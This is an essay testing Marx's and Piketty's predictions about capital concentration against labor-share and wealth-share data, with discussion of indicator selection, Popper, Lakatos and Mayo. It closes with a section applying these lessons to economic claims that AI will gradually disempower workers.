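In *Putting Distribution Back at the Center of Economics*, Piketty (2015) replied that wealth accumulates over generations, so a regression should at least use the average gap between r and g over 30 to 50 years. But a slow effect can still be large enough to detect over shorter periods. Suppose the top 1% receive capital income equal to 7% of national income and reinvest all of it. If r minus g widens by one point, that income grows 1% a year faster relative to national income, which adds 0.07 points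 to the top share after one year and 0.7 after ten. When Acemoglu and Robinson assume the same r everywhere, their margin of error is about 0.02 points in the annual data and 0.2 in the ten-year data, so they would have detected an effect of this size. Their results therefore count against the simplest version of the theory, in which the incomes of the rich grow at r while everyone else's grow at g.

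Differences between countries are weaker evidence against Piketty's model of inheritance. In that model, a higher return on capital raises everybody's wealth at first, and ownership concentrates only as luck and bequests accumulate. Xavier Gabaix and colleagues showed in 2016 that top shares adjust very slowly in models of this kind.

The annual estimates also mix the effect of r minus g with that of the business cycle. If a boom raises average income by an extra 1% and top incomes by an extra 2%, a top share of 10% rises by about 0.1 points. Fast growth would then appear to favor the rich, which would more than offset the 0.07 points. Acemoglu and Robinson report similar results when they control for GDP per person, but this may not remove the whole problem. Their method also discards any change common to all countries in a given year. Competition between governments to cut capital taxes,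 which Piketty expects to widen the gap between r and g, is partly such a change. The outcome they study is also income, much of which is pay.

A regression that met Piketty's conditions would need wealth shares and very long periods. Ten countries with a century of data each would supply only 20 to 33 observations, too few to separate the effect of r minus g from the effects of wars, taxes and house prices. Acemoglu and Robinson call their evidence tentative and accept that a higher r probably increases inequality, but they think other forces matter more.

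### Sweden, South Africa and the case against general laws

They compare the histories of Sweden and South Africa to identify those forces. In both countries, the top 1% share of income started high, fell until the 1980s and then rose. Neither country lost capital to wartime destruction, so that cause, which Piketty emphasizes, doesn't explain the fall in either.

Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the fall in Sweden's top share to democracy and the institutions that followed. The top marginal tax rate rose from around 10% in 1910 to 60% by 1940, and union membership rose from about 10% of the labor force during the First World War to more than half. But Bengtsson and colleagues found that taxes contributed little before 1950. In South Africa, the top share fell while the government was building a racial dictatorship. A 1913 law reserved 93% of the land for the white economy, and the ratio of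 white to black income per person rose from about 11 in 1911 to 14 in 1970. White workers, who belonged to the ruling coalition along with farmers and mine owners, obtained high wages that reduced the profits of white industrialists.

The comparison shows convincingly that a falling top share can coincide with growing oppression. It is weaker evidence against the capital-concentration thesis, which is about who owns capital and includes no prediction about the gap between black and white incomes. A defender of the thesis could also point out that two such different countries had similar curves, which might suggest a common cause.

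Acemoglu and Robinson argue more broadly that Ricardo, Marx and Piketty all went wrong by treating technology and politics as secondary. Their clearest example is the centralization of firms. By the end of the 1890s, a few American companies controlled more than 70% of their markets, much as Marx had predicted. Voters then obtained antitrust laws, and concentration fell. In Mexico, inequality kept growing under the dictator Porfirio Díaz until revolution broke out in 1910. Acemoglu and Robinson propose an alternative theory in which political institutions and the distribution of wealth determine who holds power, and the powerful shape economic institutions. Those institutions then affect technology, wages and the next generation's inequality.

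This theory explains why countries diverge, but it makes few predictions because similar economic changes can lead to different political responses. It is also closer to Piketty's position than the dispute suggests, since he too gives institutions and political shocks a major role and regards them as largely a product of inequality. He still differs from Acemoglu and Robinson on whether ownership tends to concentrate when politics does not intervene. They would answer that every economy has had political institutions, so there is no natural course for politics to interrupt.

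### Labor shares and wealth shares compared

The table combines Gutiérrez and Piton's corrected labor shares with the wealth estimates above. The Chinese labor share has no such correction.

| | Change in labor share, 1970–2015 | Top wealth shares since about 1980 | Did both move as the thesis predicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −7.4 points | Large rise | Yes |
| China | Fell | Large rise since 1995 | Yes |
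| France | −1.8 points | Moderate rise | Weakly |
| Italy | +3.3 points | Rise since 1995 | No, only wealth |
| Britain | +5.2 points | Small rise | No, only wealth |
| Germany | +2.5 points | Little change | No, neither |
| Canada | −12.1 points (to 2014) | No direct series | Unknown |
| Japan | +4.4 points | No direct series | Unknown |
| Sweden | No separate estimate | Little change | Unknown |

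In Italy, wealth became more concentrated without a fall in the labor share. It is less clear whether the labor share can fall sharply without changing the ownership of wealth. Canada is the best candidate for such a case, since its labor share fell further than the American one, perhaps partly because oil and mining pay little of their income to workers. A direct series of Canadian wealth shares would help to answer the question.

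## Choosing the indicator after the fact

Whether a country fits the capital-concentration thesis often depends on which data series one uses. In rich countries outside the United States, the published corporate labor share fell, but the series corrected for housing and self-employment hardly moved. A prediction that capital will gain at labor's expense doesn't specify which series to use, so supporters can cite the first and critics the second. If people pick a series after seeing how it moved, its agreement with the prediction is weak evidence for the prediction.

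### Forking paths

In *HARKing: Hypothesizing After the Results Are Known* (1998), the psychologist Norbert Kerr described researchers who form a hypothesis from their results and then present it as one they held beforehand. In a summary of *The Costs of HARKing*, Mark Rubin compares them to a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn wall, paints targets around the bullet holes and tells his friends he is a good shot.

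Researchers can have a similar problem without being dishonest, as Gelman and Loken argue in *The garden of forking paths* (2013). Suppose a psychologist expects Democrats to do better on a math test when the questions are about health care, and Republicans to do better when they are about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the psychologist can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. The psychologist runs just one test, but the scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and different data would have led the psychologist to test a different one.

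Sutch, in *The One Percent across Two Centuries*, found many such choices when he reconstructed Piketty's American wealth series, though he does not question Piketty's integrity. The estimates for 1870 covered individual men, and Piketty multiplied the top 1%'s share by 1.2, apparently to approximate households. He did not do the same for the top 10%. If he had, their 1870 share would have been 85% instead of 71%, and his series would have shown wealth becoming less concentrated by 1910 instead of more. But not all his choices favored his argument. His series for the top 1% hardly rises between 1990 and 2010, while the series Saez and Zucman later built from tax data rises from 28% to 39%.

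### The chance of a false match

Anyone testing the thesis has to choose between income and wealth, between gross and net income, and between income before and after tax, and has to decide whether to include housing and how to treat the self-employed. Not all of these choices apply to every indicator, since taxes, for example, do not normally enter the labor share. But the labor share alone can be measured gross or net, with or without housing, and with any of the four treatments of the self-employed that Elsby and colleagues compared, which gives 16 series per country. With ten countries and four start years, there are 640 changes in the labor share to choose from.

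Suppose a theory is false, but each of eight indicators still has a 20% chance of drifting clearly in the predicted direction. If the indicators are independent, the chance that none does is 0.8⁸, or 17%, so the chance that at least one matches the theory is 83%.

Real indicators are not independent. The gross and net labor shares, for example, divide the same wages by different totals. The table shows how the result changes if the eight indicators form three groups whose members always move together, or if all eight move together.

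| | At least one indicator matches | All eight match |
|---|---|---|
| Eight independent indicators | 83% | 0.0003% |
| Three independent groups | 49% | 0.8% |
| All eight move together | 20% | 20% |

Correlation among the indicators makes it less likely that one of them alone will match the prediction by luck, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence. If eight versions of the labor share all fall, together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

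Some indicators tend to move in opposite directions, which makes a false match on at least one of them more likely. A housing boom, for example, raises β but tends to lower the top 1%'s share of wealth. Someone who can cite either β or top wealth shares can therefore claim a match whether house prices or share prices rise faster. When two indicators each have a 20% chance of matching, the chance that at least one matches is 36% if they are independent and 40% if they never match together.

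### Four start years

The choice of start year can reverse the result even within the same series. The table shows the change in three American series, in percentage points. Employees' share of gross income comes from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*. The net version subtracts depreciation, using the bureau's figures. The wealth share is Saez and Zucman's 2016 series, which Sutch smooths over five years.

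| Start year | Employees' share of gross income, to 2024 | Employees' share of net income, to 2024 | Top 1% share of wealth, to 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | +2.4 | +7.2 | −7.9 |
| 1947 | −1.7 | +1.4 | +10.7 |
| 1980 | −5.8 | −5.9 | +17.3 |
| 2000 | −4.7 | −4.1 | +8.8 |

All three series moved against the thesis when measured from 1929 and strongly in its favor when measured from 1980. The direction of the change in employees' share since 1947 depends on whether one subtracts depreciation from income. Even that difference is uncertain, because a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis update in September 2026 lowered the gross share for 2024 from 51.9% to 51.4% and put 2025 at 50.9%. If depreciation is still 16.5% of income, the net share in 2025 was about 61.0%, almost the same as the 60.8% of 1947.

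The rows for 1929 and 1980 need some correction. Employees' share of income rose after 1929 partly because many self-employed people became employees. The wealth series is calculated as if rich and poor earned the same rate of return, which exaggerates the recent rise in concentration.

The year 1980 is also close to the most favorable starting point for a supporter of the thesis. Employees' net share peaked that year at 68.0%, and the smoothed wealth share had reached its low of 23.8% in 1978. Researchers often have practical reasons for starting in 1980. For instance, the World Inequality Lab's (2025) main historical series are annual only from that year and mostly give one year per decade before it. But a series that starts at an extreme will probably show a large change in the other direction, whatever the cause.

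Cette, Koehl and Philippon (2019) warn in *The Labor Share in the Long Term* that any study whose data begin between 1973 and 1983 is likely to find a spurious decline, because labor's share was unusually high in many countries after the wage increases of the 1970s. Their American series, which excludes housing, has no trend until 2000 and then falls sharply until 2015. Among ten rich countries since the 1990s, they find that the labor share fell in four, rose in five and was almost stable in one.

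One remedy is to report every defensible choice. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, propose that researchers list all the analyses that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant, and show the results together in a graph. A small version of this compares 2024 with every possible start year in the bureau's data. Employees' gross share was lower in 2024 than in any year from 1942 to 2021, by 0.3 to 6.5 points depending on the year chosen. Their net share in 2024 was within 1.3 points of its level in every year from 1953 to 1965, so on that measure the decline mostly reversed an increase in the late 1960s and the 1970s.

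### Selection on both sides

People who think recent data have revived the thesis tend to cite the gross labor share and top incomes before tax, often starting in 1980. The World Inequality Database's *New income series for the US* (2016), for example, highlights the rise in the top 1%'s income share from 11% in 1980 to 20% in 2014. Journalists sometimes switch between indicators without noticing. Kelleher (2019), in *Gilded Age 2.0*, reports that American income inequality has returned to the levels of the late 1920s, but the evidence he describes is Zucman's estimate of the top 0.1%'s share of wealth.

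Start years also affect how news outlets describe the same number. In the third quarter of 2025, the richest 1% of American households held 31.7% of the country's wealth. CBS News' *Wealth inequality in America just hit its widest gap* called this the highest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, while Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) called it the highest since the Second World War. Bloomberg's comparison needs another source for the years before 1989, and estimates for those years use different methods.

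Sceptics tend to prefer net labor shares and income after taxes and transfers. The Heritage Foundation's finding that workers' share was about the same in 2014 as in 1948 depends on both a net measure and an early starting year. Auten and Splinter's top income share rises by about four percentage points before tax but hardly at all after tax. Marginal Revolution's *The labor share is not in general falling* (2019) bases its title on results from Cette and colleagues that exclude housing. A reader objected in the comments that landlords are not part of the labor class.

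Cette and colleagues have a good reason for leaving housing out, though the reader had a point. They argue that the right treatment depends on the question. Someone studying wealth inequality must include income from housing, because it is income from capital and affects how much people own, but someone studying automation, trade or market power should exclude it, because theories about these causes concern how firms divide their output between workers and owners. Both choices are legitimate, and a researcher can make either one without first knowing which way the series moved.

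A good check is whether the economist would have chosen the same indicator if the result had been the opposite. Someone who counts houses as capital when doing so raises β in Europe should also count them when doing so lowers the top 1%'s share of European wealth. This consistency matters more than whether the economist chose the measure before or after seeing the data. Rubin (2022) argues more generally that critics have overstated the harm of forming hypotheses after the results are known. His view is fairly convincing for national accounts, because the data are public and anyone can calculate the alternatives, but less convincing for a newspaper reader who sees only one measure.

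### Taking the indicator from the prediction

A stricter rule is to take the indicator from the predictor's own text and to measure from the date the prediction appeared. The table applies this rule to Marx's and Piketty's predictions.

| | Marx | Piketty |
|---|---|---|
| Division of income | Labor's share of corporations' net output, before tax and without housing | Capital's share of national income, net and with housing |
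| Ownership | Business assets and shares held by the largest owners | Top shares of all private wealth, and the inherited part of wealth |
| Start year | 1867 | 2013 |

Marx's surplus value leaves out the replacement of worn-out machines, so the modern equivalent is a share net of depreciation. Surplus value also arises only where an owner hires workers, which excludes homeowners and self-employed farmers. His "magnates of capital" are owners of means of production, so family homes should not count toward their wealth.

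The longest records cover total wealth, including homes, so they fit Marx's wording only roughly. Sutch calculates from a sample of the 1870 census that the richest 1% of American households owned 27.8% of wealth three years after Marx's first volume appeared. Even the lower recent estimates put the top 1%'s share above 30%, so it seems to have risen, though census and modern tax data are hard to compare. In Britain, the country Marx studied most closely, the share fell from about 70% in 1910 to about 20%. Nothing in Marx's text justifies starting in 1980 or testing the law only in the United States.

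Piketty predicts that when the return on capital (r) is well above the growth rate (g), "inherited wealth will dominate wealth amassed from a lifetime's labor by a wide margin". Sutch quotes this as the book's most disturbing prediction but omits the condition. A test of the prediction has to measure inheritance and the gap between r and g, as well as top wealth shares. Supporters most often cite the top income share, which is a poor substitute because so much of top income is pay. Wolff and Gittleman did measure inheritances and found that they were a falling share of American wealth, but their data end before the book appeared in 2013. The years since then are too few to judge a process that Piketty expects to take generations.

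The rule leaves some ambiguity. When Marx writes that the number of magnates constantly diminishes, he could mean that there are fewer and fewer large owners or, more loosely, that a small group holds a growing share. The first reading is much easier to refute in a growing economy. When a text allows two readings, the fair course is to report the results for both, even if only one fits the theory.

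Critics must follow the same rule when they defend their own forecasts. Kuznets measured income before tax when he proposed that inequality narrows as economies mature. So defending his curve on the grounds that American top incomes have hardly risen after tax means defending a different forecast from his.

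## Scoring a forecast that came true late and for another reason

Marx and Piketty made different predictions, so each needs his own score on the seven claims. The table counts from 1867 for Marx and from 2013 for Piketty, and uses the available indicators closest to what each man wrote.

| Claim | Marx | Piketty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capital's share of income rises | Contradicted. It is lower in France and Britain than in his day. | Undecided. β takes decades to adjust, and only thirteen years have passed. |
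| 2. Ownership concentrates | Contradicted. The top 1%'s share of British wealth fell from about 70% in 1910 to about 20%. | Undecided. He expects the process to take generations. |
| 3. Firms centralize | Supported. Large companies run industries that small owners ran in 1867. | No claim. His theory concerns families, not firms. |
| 4. The rate of profit falls | Undecided. The American rate did not fall between 1984 and 2014, but longer estimates disagree. | Undecided. He expects a mild fall as β rises, which would also take decades. |
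| 5. Accumulation is the cause | Undecided. Automation and large firms fit his account, but nobody has shown that accumulation drove them. | Contradicted for income shares. Most estimates of σ are too low. |
| 6. The tendency is general | Contradicted. Corrected labor shares have hardly fallen in most rich countries outside North America. | Too vague. He lets policy decide the outcome, so almost any pattern of countries fits. |
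| 7. It shows within a stated time | Too vague. He gave no date. | Undecided. His projections of β run to 2100. |

Some of these verdicts are close. Piketty estimates that capital received around 40% of French and British income in the mid-1800s and 25% to 30% in the early 2000s, but those figures include housing, which Marx would have left out. American wealth seems somewhat more concentrated than it was in 1870, but British wealth does not. Centralization is Marx's clearest success, although antitrust law interrupted it and some local markets may have become less concentrated.

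People who say Marx was right after all usually have only the United States since 1980 in mind, where the labor share fell, top wealth shares rose and sales moved to large firms. On that record, the first three claims would count as supported. How much credit the thesis deserves depends on what caused these changes and how likely they were to happen anyway.

### Outcome and mechanism

An engineer warns that a bridge will collapse because its cables are rusting. Ten years later a ship hits a pier and the bridge falls. The engineer predicted the outcome correctly, but the collapse is no reason to trust his opinion of the cables on other bridges. According to *Marx's theory of social forms and Lakatos's methodology of scientific research programs*, treating a fulfilled prediction as proof commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because other causes can produce the same event.

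Bayes' theorem shows how much the cause matters. This example compares three explanations of what happens to the labor share: accumulation lowers it, growing rents lower it, or it drifts with no lasting trend. Each has a prior probability, which is how likely it seems before the evidence arrives. To update, one multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then divides each product by the sum of all three. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, not estimates.

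| | Accumulation | Rents | No trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the labor share falls | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Probability after the labor share falls | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Chance that profits rise while payments for capital fall | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability after both pieces of evidence | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

For accumulation, the product is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Dividing this by 0.55, the sum of the three products, gives 0.29. A falling labor share therefore makes accumulation more credible, but it makes rents more credible in the same proportion, since both explanations predicted it equally well. Only evidence about the mechanism can distinguish between them. Barkai's finding that economic profit rose while required payments for capital fell lowers accumulation to 0.11, below the 0.2 it had before its prediction came true.

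The result is sensitive to the 0.2 in the fourth row. A defender of Marx could say that in his account accumulation also builds dominant firms, so rising profits should surprise him less than they surprise Piketty. Changing the 0.2 to 0.5 gives accumulation a final probability of 0.23, slightly above where it began, and rents 0.55. This defense has some basis in Marx, who wrote about centralization in 1867, but he did not say that payments for capital would shrink relative to output. If Karabarbounis and Neiman are right that capital did not become cheaper for firms, the second piece of evidence is weaker and all three probabilities should move less.

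### Forecasts without a date

Marx gave no date, so his forecast cannot strictly be late, but its success is weaker evidence for his theory. If there is a 20% chance that the labor share falls clearly in any given decade through luck alone, a false theory that names one decade has a 20% chance of success. One that names no date has a 96% chance of at least one success in the fifteen decades from 1867 to 2017, assuming that the decades are independent. Even if the fall were certain under a true theory, success would multiply that theory's odds against luck by 5 with a named decade and by only 1.04 without one. A lasting fall would be less likely to happen by luck, but Marx did not say how long it had to last either.

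In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how specialists who had made conditional forecasts of political events reacted to the results. Many who were wrong defended their views instead of revising them. One common defense was that they were just "off on timing", for example that a country had not broken up yet but would. Experts who strongly preferred simple theories and definite explanations were more prone to such reasoning.

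Timing can still be a fair excuse, as it was for Halley's comet. In November 1758 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut announced that the comet would return late because Jupiter and Saturn had slowed it by about 618 days. He predicted that it would pass closest to the sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month, and it did so on March 13. Clairaut named the cause of the delay before the comet appeared, calculated the length of the delay from a theory that worked elsewhere, and said when it would end.

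Marx met only the first of these three conditions for his six counteracting influences, and none of them for war, inflation and progressive taxation. Piketty could better justify a future delay, because he has said in advance that heavy taxes or fast growth would hold back concentration, and both are easy to measure. If top wealth shares stay flat in a country with low taxes and slow growth, he cannot explain the delay this way. Defenders of Kuznets are in no better position to blame timing, because Kuznets waves have no dates either.

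### Popper's charge and Lakatos's answer

In *Science*, Karl Popper (1962) accused Marx's followers of making his theory irrefutable. Marx's early predictions about the coming social revolution were testable, Popper wrote, and turned out false, but his followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until they agreed. Popper called this a "conventionalist twist." As a student in Vienna in 1919, he had noticed that his Marxist friends found confirmation of their theory on every page of the newspaper. He concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people without the theory would have expected to fail.

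Popper's example is the revolution, and the labor share has a different history. Marx himself attached unmeasured counteracting influences to the law of accumulation, so his followers didn't have to add them later to save it, but the law was hard to refute from the start. The forecast of a falling labor share did become risky in the 1960s, when most economists expected constant shares. Someone who repeated it then, with a date and a named indicator, would have deserved credit by Popper's standard.

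Later explanations of the mid-century decline in inequality are also less suspicious than they look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains that Popper objected to repairing a theory with a claim that nobody can test independently. Piketty's appeal to war and inflation can be tested independently, because historians can use price records to check how much bondholders lost.

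Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who developed Popper's ideas, thought scientists were right not to give up a theory at its first failure. In his view, they protect a hard core of beliefs by adjusting the assumptions around it. The adjustments are progressive if they predict new facts that researchers then find, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. For comparison, *Science as Successful Prediction* gives his standard that a theory is acceptable only if it has led to the discovery of facts that its predecessor or rival did not predict.

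Lakatos said in a 1973 radio talk that Marxism had never successfully predicted a striking new fact. Baran and Sweezy's rising surplus is a harder case for him, because the prediction was new and calculated profits eventually rose, after first falling. A theory that predicted a lower labor share did better after 2000 than Kaldor's claim of constant shares, but Piketty's theory of accumulation has no such advantage over Kalecki's theory of monopoly.

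The two philosophers disagree most about how long to wait before giving up on a theory. Popper wanted people to agree beforehand on which observations would refute it. Lakatos allowed a degenerating program to recover and set no deadline, and his friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected that under such a standard no one ever has to abandon a program. Popper's demand seems more useful for a forecast already more than 150 years old. Lakatos's comparison with rivals is still needed, because Kuznets's forecast also failed.

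### Whether it matters that the forecast came first

Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it. Keynes rejected this view in 1921, calling the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason adds the support. On his view, Marx gets no extra credit for having made his prediction in 1867. His argument that competition forces owners to reinvest could count in his favor, but its strength has not changed since then.

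Patrick Maher defended predictivism with a thought experiment about coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and predicts heads on the next. Another writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person's forecast of the last toss, because 99 correct guesses are strong evidence of a reliable method. But the argument depends on a long run of successes. Predicting whether the labor share will rise or fall is closer to calling one toss, and Marx's record on the seven claims is mixed, so even if Maher is right, these predictions are little evidence that Marx had a reliable method.

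In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall argues that what matters is whether the theorist needed the data to fill in a number that the core theory leaves open, not whether the theory or the data came first. If the theorist did need them, the data support that version of the theory only if there is separate evidence for the core. Piketty's σ fits this description very well, since he inferred it from the history of β and capital's share. That history therefore cannot also count as evidence that accumulation raised capital's share, and most independent estimates of σ do not provide the separate evidence.

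### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2004) holds that a result is good evidence that an error is absent only if the test would very probably have detected the error had it been there. In the illustrative example, the labor share would still have fallen with a probability of 0.8 if rents were the true cause and accumulation had no effect, so a test based only on the labor share had a one in five chance of detecting the error. Splitting capital's income into profit and required payments was a much harder test of the accumulation explanation, which failed it on Barkai's figures.

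Mayo's standard is more lenient than Popper's about explanations made after the event. Mayo (2014) examines cases where researchers use data to construct a hypothesis and then use the same data as evidence for it. This is harmless when the procedure could hardly have led to a false answer. For example, a teacher who averages every student's test score bases a claim about the class average on the data, and that claim is as well tested as it could be. The measured loss on a French bond between 1913 and 1950 is similar. An economist who searches hundreds of labor-share series for one that fell has tested the theory poorly, because the search would probably succeed even if the theory were false.

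Many Bayesians disagree. They hold that once the data are in, all that matters is how probable each theory makes the observed data, a rule called the likelihood principle. Mayo (2025) defends severity against this view. Mayo would discount a hand-picked series because of the search behind it, whereas a strict follower of the principle would ignore the search. A careful Bayesian would reach a conclusion close to Mayo's by counting the rejected series as data too, which requires knowing that they exist.

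Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, also distinguishes well-tested claims from highly probable ones. In the example, rents are the most probable of the three explanations, with a final probability of 0.64. But that explanation has not passed a severe test, because the pattern of rising profits and falling payments for capital had a 50% chance of appearing even with no trend.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

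Marx's defenders can also excuse the miss between 1914 and 1980 by arguing that his prediction changed the outcome. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) that a public prediction can alter the events it describes, and he used Marx as an example. Socialists spread the prediction that wealth would concentrate and the masses would grow poorer. Workers who heard it organized, bargained collectively and slowed the development Marx had predicted. Popper called any influence of a prediction on its own outcome the "Oedipus effect", after the oracle whose warning set off the events it foretold.

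Evidence suggests that fear of the predicted outcome changed policy. Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance for German workers in 1883, five years after banning socialist organizations, hoping to draw workers away from socialism. Magnus Rasmussen and Carl Henrik Knutsen found that after the Russian Revolution, social policy expanded more in countries where the new Communist International had invited local groups to join. But these governments feared revolution, and they could fear it without believing anything about capital's share of income. British workers also formed unions, and Parliament limited factory hours, decades before *Capital* appeared, so Marx's forecast may have strengthened the response to inequality but did not start it.

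The excuse makes the thesis untestable if it is used without limits, because even a failure of wealth to concentrate can be credited to Marx's warning. The thesis can still be tested in places where nobody acted on the warning. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail, and after expensive repairs very little went wrong. Critics then noted that countries such as Italy had prepared much less and also had few failures, which they took as a sign that the warning had been exaggerated.

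The same check partly supports Marx on ownership. Wealth concentration rose in France before 1914 and fell relatively little in Switzerland, and taxes were low in both cases. Sweden is the main evidence against the excuse, although its labor movement was already strong when inequality fell.

If unions and taxes kept capital from concentrating in the mid-century decades, that period doesn't count as a failure of the forecast. It can't count as a success either, because it provides little evidence about whether capital would have concentrated without them. This defense also doesn't support the forecast's account of the cause, because a labor share that follows union power is evidence about bargaining rather than accumulation.

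## What the case implies for gradual-disempowerment claims

In the claim that AI will gradually disempower people, as in Marx's, competition leads to an outcome that nobody planned. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition will force firms and governments to hand work and decisions to AI, because those that keep relying on people will lose to those that don't.

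Their economic argument is that economies serve people because people have money to spend, and most people have money because someone needs their work. Governments likewise depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Voting and boycotts give people some deliberate influence, but Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human labor has mattered more. If AI does the work more cheaply, that need disappears and labor's share of GDP tends toward zero. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move to others, but AI could compete for nearly all cognitive work, including the kind of new tasks that, on Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, offset almost all displacement in the four decades after 1947.

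In the milder version of this future, people stay well off through transfers or capital ownership but lose influence over what the economy produces. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators of gradual disempowerment. For the economy, they would track the labor share, an "AI share of GDP" separate from labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and AI spending that nobody supervises. For culture, they suggest the proportion of popular content that AI creates, and for politics, the complexity of legislation and AI's role in courts and security forces. They leave the critical thresholds to future research and give no dates, so their claim is as hard to test as Marx's was.

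### The 60% baseline

Kulveit and colleagues, citing Kaldor, write that labor's share of American GDP has been "remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century". But their dataset, the Penn World Table, begins in 1950, and older estimates that seemed to show a constant share had partly assumed it. Sixty percent is reasonable for a measure that includes the self-employed, but the claim of stability is harder to defend, since Karabarbounis finds that the share has fallen 5.4 points since 1929.

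This error affects tests of the argument but does not refute it, because the argument concerns what happens once AI replaces workers. Labor's latest share of nonfarm output is 53.0%. Anyone who measures from a flat 60% would count the whole gap as a possible effect of AI, although half of it already existed in 2017.

The older decline is also far too slow to disempower anyone soon. Employees' share of gross domestic income has fallen by about 2 percentage points per decade since 2000, and at that pace it would take roughly 250 years to reach zero. The gradual-disempowerment claim therefore requires the decline to accelerate sharply.

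The falling labor share has not yet made households less important as consumers. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at a fairly stable 70% or so of American GDP. Employees' share of income has fallen by more than eight percentage points since 1970, so households must have made up the difference with other income, such as dividends and public benefits, or by saving less.

### AI and the record lows of 2026

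In the third quarter of 2026, employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. The year is on track to be the first since 1929 in which employees receive less than half.

Economists who commented on the record lows mostly expect AI's effect to come later. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the decline largely predate the AI boom and came from a decade of ordinary automation, cost discipline and capital spending. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, blames workers' lack of leverage. Scheid (2026), in *Labor share of economic growth hits new low*, writes that AI adoption could further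 the trend. These comments are brief, but they are consistent with Haver Analytics' adjusted labor share, which had not fallen by early 2026.

Even the falls later in 2026 are weak evidence that AI is displacing workers, because the older causes could have produced them too. Suppose the labor share had an 80% chance of falling if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, and a 65% chance if only the older causes were at work. Observing a fall would raise the odds of large-scale replacement by less than a quarter.

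The AI boom can also lower the labor share without replacing workers. Domestic corporate profits reached a record 13.2% of domestic income in the third quarter, up from 9% in the year before the pandemic, Hindustan Times reports. Jason Draho of UBS expects competition to make it harder for companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, to keep earning such large profits. If a chip designer's profits account for part of the fall in the labor share, AI contributed to that part by generating economic profit rather than by substituting for labor.

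Comparing wages with costs as well as with output is one way to distinguish the effects of higher prices from those of AI. In this hypothetical firm, both reduce labor's share of output by the same amount, but only AI reduces labor's share of costs.

| | Before | The firm raises its prices | AI replaces some workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| Cost of capital, including AI | 30 | 30 | 35 |
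| Economic profit | 10 | 21 | 11 |
| Labor's share of output | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Labor's share of costs | 67% | 67% | 61% |

The comparison is only as reliable as the estimated cost of capital, which economists dispute. Offshoring and non-AI machines can also reduce labor's share of costs, so researchers would need to check whether the share fell most in industries that use AI heavily, and whether it fell faster in those industries after they adopted AI than before.

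Revisions are easier to rule out if we wait for the annual update of the national accounts and average over several years. Single quarters are very noisy. In FRED's *Business Sector* (2026), the labor share rose at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and fell at an annual rate of 4.9% in the second quarter of 2026.

### Wrong about the past, right about the future

The economist Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. Capital accumulation used to limit itself because machines were of little use without workers. If robots and AI can do all the work, additional machines stay useful however many there are, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) rises above 1.

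Suppose labor starts with 60% of income and capital per worker grows a hundredfold. With the standard formula used for Piketty's model, labor's share rises to 97% if σ is 0.6. It falls to 24% if σ is 1.5 and to 6.5% if σ is 3.

On this view, the past is a poor guide. Piketty's mistake about earlier technology is not evidence against the forecast, because σ depends on what machines can do. The recent fall in the labor share doesn't support the forecast either, because σ was probably still below 1 when it happened.

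Ownership would also matter more. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households held 54% of publicly traded stock in 2023, while the bottom half held 1%. Private companies, which most small investors cannot buy into, hold 19% of corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. If nearly all income came from capital, the wealth of heirs and patient investors would outgrow everyone else's. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a globally coordinated progressive tax on capital could prevent this.

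Their argument assumes full automation, and Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh showed in 2024 how much depends on that assumption. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, describes their four scenarios. In the first, there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, so some work always remains for people and labor can keep its share. In the second, the brain's finite computing power limits task complexity, and labor's share collapses when automation eventually reaches that limit. The third is a faster version of the second. In the fourth, society reserves some jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for humans, and wages keep growing, though output is lower than it would otherwise be.

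Kulveit and colleagues base their chart of future wages on this work, and Nottingham identifies the second scenario as the chart's model. Past wage data cannot show which scenario is right, because every past economy had many tasks that only people could do. Nottingham at first hoped that people could keep inventing harder tasks, but later accepted Trammell's objection that high wages give firms a reason to automate those tasks too.

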